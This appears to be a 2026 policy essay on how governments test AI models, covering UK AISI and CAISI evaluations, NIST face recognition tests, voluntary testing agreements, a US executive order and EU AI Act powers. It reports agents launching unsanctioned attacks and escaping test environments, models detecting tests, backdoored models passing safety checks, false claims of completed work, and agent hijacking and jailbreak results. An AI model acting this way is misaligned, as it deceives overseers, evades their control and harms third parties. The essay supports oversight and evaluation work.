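Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, treated the British incident as a reason to keep testing. He told The Indian Express that finding new behaviour of this kind was "exactly what AISI was set up to do", and that the public couldn't use the versions involved. He has a point, since users might otherwise have been the first to discover this behaviour. But the software maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and UK AISI could have learned much the same thing with less risk. On 28 September it published a test for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, a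 later OpenAI model, and said the test was run entirely in simulation. The institute found that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The British accident also interrupted testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and did not announce until the start of October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its work. By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design. Live monitoring should do most to prevent a delay like the one in July, because staff can stop an agent before it acts again. But tighter internet controls may make an agent seem less capable than it is if they deny it tools a real attacker would use.

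In October 2026 the US centre, the NSA and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents defy their operators during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists several, including watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government. Another is to confirm that an incident is contained before letting the agents resume work.

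## Evaluating systems already in use

A developer can change an AI model soon after a government has tested it. Suppose a company updates its model once a month, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of weakening a safeguard that worked in testing. Over a year, there is about a 46 per cent chance that at least one update weakens it.

An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when it gains new tools or users. A chatbot that obeys instructions hidden in a web page does little harm if it can only write replies. Once a company connects it to staff email, an outsider can exploit the same weakness to send messages in the company's name. Testers can't try every combination of tools or foresee everyone who will use the model.

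*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, describes an AI agent that learned to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. More tests with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the fault.

Governments may also lack access to a model before its release, as they usually do with Chinese models. For all these reasons, they need to keep testing commercial AI. NIST has been doing this longest with face recognition.

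### NIST's face recognition tests

A developer that wants NIST to test its software submits a copy and agrees that NIST may publish the results. NIST then runs the software, unchanged, on photographs the government already holds. Since 2017 it has reported about once a month on how accuracy differs between groups of people.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) studied these differences on a larger scale in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, testing 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Earlier projects such as Gender Shades had tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, rather than software that recognises who the person is.

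Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the system treats them as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. When the software controls a locked door, a false positive lets in an impostor, while a false negative usually just makes someone try again.

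False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. If a system wrongly matches 10 in every million pairs of different Eastern Europeans, a rate 100 times higher means 1,000 false matches per million pairs. Most algorithms also produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

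Most academic studies had hidden these gaps because they compared groups at equal false positive rates. This in effect gives each group its own threshold, whereas nearly all real systems use one threshold for everybody.

The gaps are not inevitable. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, perhaps because their developers had trained them on more such faces, though the study did not investigate causes. Some algorithms that search a whole database for a face, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, emphasises this result in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* and adds that key US government programmes use the most accurate technology. The association is right that the software need not be biased,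 but that is little help to someone whose employer or local police force bought a worse product.

NIST had been giving developers figures on group differences since 2017, hoping they would fix the problem. Grother and colleagues thought some might have done so, but that developers took part mainly to reduce their overall false negative rate. The researchers therefore planned to report results in a way that would encourage developers to equalise false positive rates. Developers work on whatever improves their results in a public test, so NIST's choice of what to report can matter as much as the quality of its measurements. In 2023 NIST split the programme into one for face recognition and one for other face analysis, such as estimating age.

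Even this programme tests the software more than how it is used. Some of the algorithms were prototypes, and the 2019 study used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. The study also left out the people who act on the results. In a police search, for example, the software may return 50 possible matches, however poor, and an officer picks one, so whether the wrong person is arrested depends largely on the officer's judgement. Grother and colleagues advise anyone who runs a system to test it on their own images.

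### Chinese models that anyone can download

The US centre can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model completed over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

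The largest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

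The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Testing only in English can miss most of this problem. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published results for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. To combine scores from many benchmarks, it used a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model completes the task with probability

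*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. But the eight-month figure is an average over five fields. The model slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but scored 44 per cent on an unpublished programming test, compared with 60 per cent for Opus.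 Results for the kind of work a buyer needs done are therefore more useful to that buyer than the average.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. Z.ai could not see the questions or alter the model during the test, but its own online service might behave differently. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so even a model that scores well on refusals offers little protection against a determined criminal.

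Testing after release can leave defenders very little time to prepare. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In the 32-step network attack that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Owners of small, poorly defended networks had four days' warning before attackers could expect to run the model on their own machines. The preliminary evaluation covered only cyber capabilities.

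### Whether politics shaped the comparison

Politics influenced what the centre tested. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman who hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

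In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes AI models with few restrictions and has a stake in open-weight AI. He points out that the report found no spyware in the models, and that a model running on someone's own computer sends no data to China. Both points are fair, but they don't address the finding on hijacking, a weakness that an attacker can exploit wherever the model runs. One of the four American models in the comparison was OpenAI's gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong to claim that the centre compared DeepSeek with no other open models.

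He has a stronger case when he complains that outsiders cannot check results from private benchmarks and that the centre did not test American models for American bias. A fairer evaluation would ask every model about sensitive matters in several countries, including the United States.

CAISI's later results don't look like propaganda, because some of them favour Chinese models. The first evaluation found an American model cheaper, but in 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. The results therefore deserve more trust than the politicians' account of them. Readers can check for bias this way only while results are public, and ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

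### Testing before a public body buys

Testing an AI system is easier for a public body that plans to buy it, because the body knows how it will use the system. Suppose a benefits office wants software to summarise letters from claimants. It could try the software on 500 old letters whose important facts staff have already recorded, and keep another 200 for retesting after each update. The contract could require the supplier to announce updates and let the office stop paying if accuracy fell. The US centre's agreement with the General Services Administration could spread such tests across the federal government, so that each office wouldn't have to design its own.

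Evaluation is harder for armed forces because war produces situations that nobody rehearsed. CNAS cites a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile in 1991 because of a software error in its timing system. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace an error like that through a program's explicit rules, but not through a neural network that learned its behaviour from data.

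Some models also seem to detect when they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often.

CNAS warns that if military buyers reject any model whose written reasoning includes plans to deceive, this could encourage developers to train the model to hide such reasoning rather than to stop deceiving. It recommends that buyers also find out how the developer trained the model. Anthropic researchers have built models that passed standard safety tests and misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared. The Defense Department's strategy of January 2026 accepts some risk of imperfect alignment in return for speed, which makes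 it more important to keep checking systems after delivery.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting can reveal to officials failures that no tester thought to look for. In 2021 the US road safety agency ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency can use these reports to look for patterns across companies, such as repeated crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

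Incident reports are hard to interpret without knowing how many people use a system. Suppose one chatbot has 10 million users and 40 reported incidents, and another has 1 million users and 20 reported incidents. The first has more reports, but only 4 per million users, compared with 20 per million for the second. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists the number of users as something a government could measure. In 2023 it also recommended that Britain start a national public record of harm and failures caused by AI.

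Companies that monitor their systems carefully also find more failures to report, so a regulator that punished companies for the number of reports would discourage monitoring. Punishing late or missing reports would work better. OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident suggests that companies also need clear rules about what to report.

### Samples of real use

Evaluators can examine a random sample of what a system does to find problems that users never report. CNAS describes how OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of those with real users. The model's responses sometimes included claims that contradicted its reasoning, such as that it had done something when it had not. A user who believed such a claim would have had no reason to report it.

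Evaluators need very large samples to find rare faults, as they do in testing before release. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and may not want a stranger to read those conversations.

Software can reduce the number of conversations staff must read, but not to zero. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 in which the model gives dangerous advice. A program finds 900 of them, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would have to read 10,890 conversations, of which about 92 per cent are harmless.

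A government could protect privacy by having the company do the search and report only the totals, though it would then depend on the company's honesty. To check, officials could have 100 conversations with the system that show the fault, without telling the company which ones they are, and see how many its search finds. None of this works for an open-weight model running on a private computer, because no company or official can see how people use it.

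### Follow-up studies of outcomes

Even a large sample of conversations doesn't show what happened to people afterwards. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan evaluated a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by comparing its warnings with patients' later records. The program had missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The researchers could make this comparison because the hospital's records showed who had become ill whether or not the program had given a warning.

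To find out whether a system improves outcomes, researchers also need to know what would have happened without it. A health service that plans to install a program in 40 hospitals could choose 20 at random to start in January and let the others start in July. If deaths from sepsis fell further in the first group during those six months, the program would be the likely reason. This takes little extra effort if the service can't install the program everywhere at once anyway. But AI changes quickly, and the developer may replace the version being studied before the six months are over.

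### Cars and medicines

Tests of AI systems can be less informative than the American government's crash tests of cars, with which people often compare them. A developer can alter an AI model overnight, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Crash tests are informative because a car's frame stays much the same after it leaves the factory, and hitting a wall has the same effect on it in a laboratory as on the road.

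A similar problem arose in the motor industry when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. This case is a better guide for AI than the crash test because it shows why evaluators should also measure a product in ordinary use.

Drug regulators expect to learn more about a drug after they approve it. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect, and doctors can report suspected cases. AI failures can be just as rare, so evaluators could also collect reports of suspected failures once a system is in use.

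The comparison with medicines fails in other ways. A drug stays the same from year to year, but an AI system can change. Patients usually know what drugs they have taken, whereas an AI system can harm people who have never used it or even heard of it. Doctors prescribe a drug for particular illnesses and know roughly what to watch for, while people use the same AI model to write poems, give legal advice and attack computer networks. Regulators can withdraw a dangerous drug from pharmacies, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

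### Records, and who must act

Many of these methods depend on records that only the company has, including the number of users, the dates of updates and what the system did before an accident. Companies have good reason to protect some of this information, because a rival could learn from it and an attacker could use details of a weakness. A law can give officials access, as the EU's does for the most widely used types of model, but the officials would still have to keep the records secure. A government can reduce the risk by asking for less information, such as the number of users but not their names when it calculates an accident rate.

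Somebody must also have the power and the duty to respond to a bad result. NIST can publish a face recognition algorithm's error rates, but it doesn't decide whether a police force may use the algorithm. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a difference in error rates between groups was tolerable for any use of the technology. A police chief who learned that false matches were 20 times more common in one group than in another would have had no official limit to judge that against.

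Responsibility is less clear when thousands of organisations depend on the same model. If the model starts giving wrong drug doses and making bad credit decisions after an update, hospital and banking regulators could each investigate but may not understand the underlying fault. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a central body that monitors the developers of such models and works with each industry's regulators. The developer could then repair the model while hospitals went back to the earlier version.

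Officials can agree on these steps before anything goes wrong. A hospital's contract could, for example, require the hospital to stop using a program that misses more than 10 per cent of sepsis cases in a month, and name the manager who must switch it off. No one outside the organisations that use an open-weight model can switch it off for them. The most a government can do for everyone else is warn them and help them defend themselves against people who misuse the model.

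## Testing by voluntary agreement

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers decides who can examine it before release. Officials have to ask for access unless a law gives them the right to test the model. Britain and the United States have both relied on voluntary agreement since they founded their testing bodies in 2023.

A voluntary agreement gives a government early access to a company's model, often with help from the people who built it, without the need for new legislation. The company gets testing by specialists who may know things its own staff don't, and it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, says the US centre's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements Microsoft's own tests, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

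Voluntary testing carries risks for both companies and the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It also warns that attackers may target the federal systems that hold these details.

A company also has to think about what officials might do with a bad result. Suppose a review costs the company $5 million in staff time and delay, and has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cost it $400 million. Taking part is then worth $15 million on average. If taking part also created a 2 per cent chance that officials would block the model, costing the company $1 billion, the expected loss of $20 million would outweigh the gain. But if officials could block the model just as easily without the company's help, refusing wouldn't remove that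 risk, and the company would still do better to take part.

### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the US centre in 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and some frontier developers had not signed one.

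On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says they build on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to follow the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to NewsGhana, the centre also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A new administration therefore changed the terms of testing without a vote in Congress, and both companies stayed in the programme. Meta, another large American developer, had no announced agreement.

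The 2026 agreements cover tests before and after release, tests of models with reduced safeguards, and work in classified settings. NIST says the terms are flexible enough for testers to respond quickly as AI advances.

In May the centre claimed more than 40 evaluations, but these appear to include tests done after release, not just pre-release reviews. The total also doesn't show how thorough each test was or whether any developer changed a model as a result. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

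### British access

UK AISI also depends on companies' goodwill. It routinely tests advanced models before their public release on a voluntary basis, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Its director, Henry de Zoete, attributes this access to its "trusted relationships" with developers.

The main difference is how much other power each government has over the companies. The US centre is part of a government that buys AI systems from American developers and can restrict their exports. Britain has much less power over a company in California, so UK AISI has to offer testing that developers find useful. The institute also publishes many of its results, as it did for Mythos Preview, so a company that cooperates accepts some public scrutiny.

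### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a separate American review that covers only cyber capabilities. Under Section 3, the treasury secretary, the NSA (through the Secretary of War) and the cybersecurity agency CISA (through the Secretary of Homeland Security) had 60 days to design it. NIST, the parent of the existing testing centre, had only a consultative role.

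Under section 3(a), the agencies must build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and argues that the same person shouldn't set the standard and decide which models meet it.

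Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model qualified. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. It adds that the public cannot comment on secret criteria, though it usually can comment when a federal agency sets a standard. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it, though the US centre could still test that model under its own agreements.

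Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. The first lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.

The second part lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Many accounts wrongly describe this as access before public release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, for example, opens with this error, though it gives the correct wording further down.

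The mistake matters because partners may get a model long before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 April and to everyone on 1 July. The government could have it from 2 March. If the 30 days ran up to public release instead, officials would first see the model on 1 June, two months after the banks. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a three-day review would fit the wording. The clause doesn't deal with a developer that releases a model to everyone at once.

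The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine those terms before taking part, because the order left the details to later negotiation.

In the third part, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can find and fix their weaknesses early. Elsewhere in the order, Trump names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might get access to covered models. But no published criteria define a trusted partner, so a bank that is left out can't tell why a rival got a powerful model first. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

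Section 3(c) of the order bars anyone from reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This limit applies only to powers claimed under section 3. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so an agency could still restrict a model under another law, and one did so ten days later. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court.

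### What is known of the finished framework

The administration finished the framework by its early August 2026 deadline, and talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House official who announced it on 3 August did not immediately explain what officials would measure or how they would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also did not disclose when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

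The text was still unpublished in mid-October, but the companies probably know more than the public. Rozen reports that Sam Altman visited the White House the week before the announcement to discuss the tests and OpenAI's coming models, and that officials invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day. OpenAI says it submitted Astra for government review, which suggests that at least one company has used the process, but the public doesn't know whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model.

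Later announcements have made it harder to tell what is voluntary. On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Yet the voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published that month include notifying the government, as ExecutiveGov reported. In December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. They announced dates for internal controls, board reviews and outside auditors, but none for government tests, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

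### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released its most advanced model in two versions. Fable 5 was public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was released to a much smaller group. In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

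At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive under its export control powers, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even when that person is in the United States. The directive was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

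Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to separate its users by nationality, although the government had not ordered it to cut off American customers. Dean Ball, a former White House official, thought users might have to prove their citizenship, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. The government said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that gave it Mythos-level capabilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. If so, suspending Fable did little for security. But Anthropic had a commercial interest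 in playing the problem down, and the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the directive. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to the company that it had pledged to deter and address security risks and had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Lutnick also wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. A voluntary review would not require government approval, so the word "approve" supports the critics who saw the arrangement as effectively a licence.

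The episode is weaker evidence that the testing agreements had become compulsory. The government acted under export law, and the finding that prompted it to act reportedly came from Amazon, not from a government test. Anthropic's cooperation with official evaluations didn't protect it, but it would have been just as exposed if it had refused them all. The company was also suing the Pentagon at the time over its designation as a supply-chain risk, which makes it less certain that security was the government's only concern, though nobody has shown otherwise.

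OpenAI's experience gives more reason to doubt that a voluntary system will stay voluntary. In the same month, the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners, and OpenAI agreed to start with partners the administration had approved. Gold quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The White House didn't need to issue a public directive, because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a rival's best models, and a company in that position can't treat an official request as optional.

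Anthropic accepts government power over models in principle. Days before the directive, it had publicly called for stronger oversight, including ways to block models that pose catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express. It complained that officials had acted without giving it proper evidence. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer could effectively halt the release of new frontier models, since it doubts that any model can yet resist every jailbreak.

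### The request about UK AISI

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person who knew of the request, according to the Greek news report *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on enikos.gr. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. There is therefore good evidence that the request was made, although its wording isn't public.

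The American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic said Mythos 5.1, which it had not given to UK AISI, was available only to certain American organisations. According to enikos.gr, it also wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as soon as possible. The company declined to comment on Politico's story, so the link between the request and its decision is likely but unconfirmed.

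De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his institute lacked access to the model. He also said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI could still have followed the White House's request, which concerned who tested first, if American agencies had already finished testing Astra.

Even a request that only changes the order of testing can add weeks of delay. If American officials took 30 days and UK AISI then needed four weeks, both results would take 58 days, compared with 30 if the two worked at the same time. A developer in a hurry would probably release the model before UK AISI had finished.

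The request apparently had no legal force. Politico presented it as a choice between withholding models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House. Displeasing the White House matters a great deal to a company whose products the US government has recently suspended. Britain had little leverage to counter that pressure. The British government played down the effect and said that UK AISI was still working closely with American officials and both companies.

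The Trump administration has since reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times, so the reversal is less well established than the request. If the report is right, companies can again give Britain early access without offending the administration. But UK AISI still has no right of access to the next model, and US officials could change their minds again before that model is ready.

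### Weighing the design

American officials set up their framework in two months, much faster than Congress usually passes a law, but a later president can cancel it just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Biden's October 2023 order on AI included some similar tasks. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. The testing agreements stayed in place, probably because the companies and the new administration still saw some use in them.

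A voluntary system can also get more help from companies. A law can force a developer to hand over a model, but testers may need the developer's engineers to explain which tools and instructions get the best results. Engineers who resent an inspection can answer slowly and volunteer nothing. This advantage shrinks if companies come to see the voluntary review as a licence, because they then have the same reasons to be guarded as under a mandatory system, without the protections a law might give them.

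The most obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can decline, and the least careful developers may be the most likely to do so. Suppose six developers have one model each, five take part, and testing halves the risk from each model tested. The total risk falls by about 42 per cent if all six models were equally risky before testing, but by only 25 per cent if the untested model accounted for half of the total.

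In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

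Social pressure may persuade some reluctant companies to take part. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers participate, customers and others will start to treat government review as part of reasonable care. Foreign developers may still decline, since their own governments might object if they gave a model to an American intelligence agency.

Testers who find a serious fault can't make the developer fix it. They can try to persuade the developer, warn likely victims or, if the agreement allows it, publish what they found. If the developer refuses to act, the government has to look for a power in some other law, which may be too broad. The export directive, for example, was meant to keep two models from foreigners, but it took them away from Americans as well.

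Secret criteria make mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the NSA's benchmark had a threshold of 60 per cent, and a tenth of its tasks had faulty answer keys that rejected correct solutions. A model that could solve 65 per cent of the tasks would score about 58.5 per cent and would not be designated. Researchers often find such faults in public benchmarks because anyone can examine the questions. The NSA can't publish questions that would help attackers, but it could let outsiders with security clearance check them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors for this purpose.

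Supporters of voluntary commitments value their flexibility. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish companies that break public promises. That would help little with testing agreements whose terms outsiders can't see. Cato also complains that the commitments leave companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene.

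The administration could settle much of that without making tests compulsory. It could publish a rule stating what kind of finding justifies restricting a model, which official decides, what evidence the company will see and how soon it can appeal. If such a rule had existed, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to answer, and OpenAI could have judged whether it was free to refuse the request to limit GPT-5.6.

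## Testing required by law and testing by approved private bodies

A law can settle questions that a voluntary agreement leaves open, such as whether a developer may refuse a test. EU law lets a public body demand access to a model and examine it. Illinois will require large developers to hire private auditors, while California will approve auditors without requiring anyone to use them.

### What the EU can demand

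The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if a company's written answers haven't settled whether the company is obeying the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

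The office can conduct the second kind of investigation only on the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office an alert. Before either kind of investigation, the office must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how the European Commission will get access to AI models. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the servers that run the model and any access the company gives its own employees. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection, since a slow one can make a test impossible. One attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack could use 100 million tokens, which would take about 23 days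 at 50 tokens a second but 28 hours at 1,000.

The Commission can order the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. UK AISI has to ask developers to promise not to log its questions, so the law gives testers a clear advantage here.

A company that refuses access faces a fine. The maximum for breaches of these rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond.

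The Commission can keep a model off the market before it finishes investigating if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a company has broken the Act. This power would be less useful against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. But developers don't have to wait for an evaluation, so most models will probably reach the public without one.

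### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

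The Commission spoke more sternly after OpenAI disclosed more incidents involving its agents. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also told developers to sort out their own problems.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said that the companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Her staff were still analysing the answers to the first requests.

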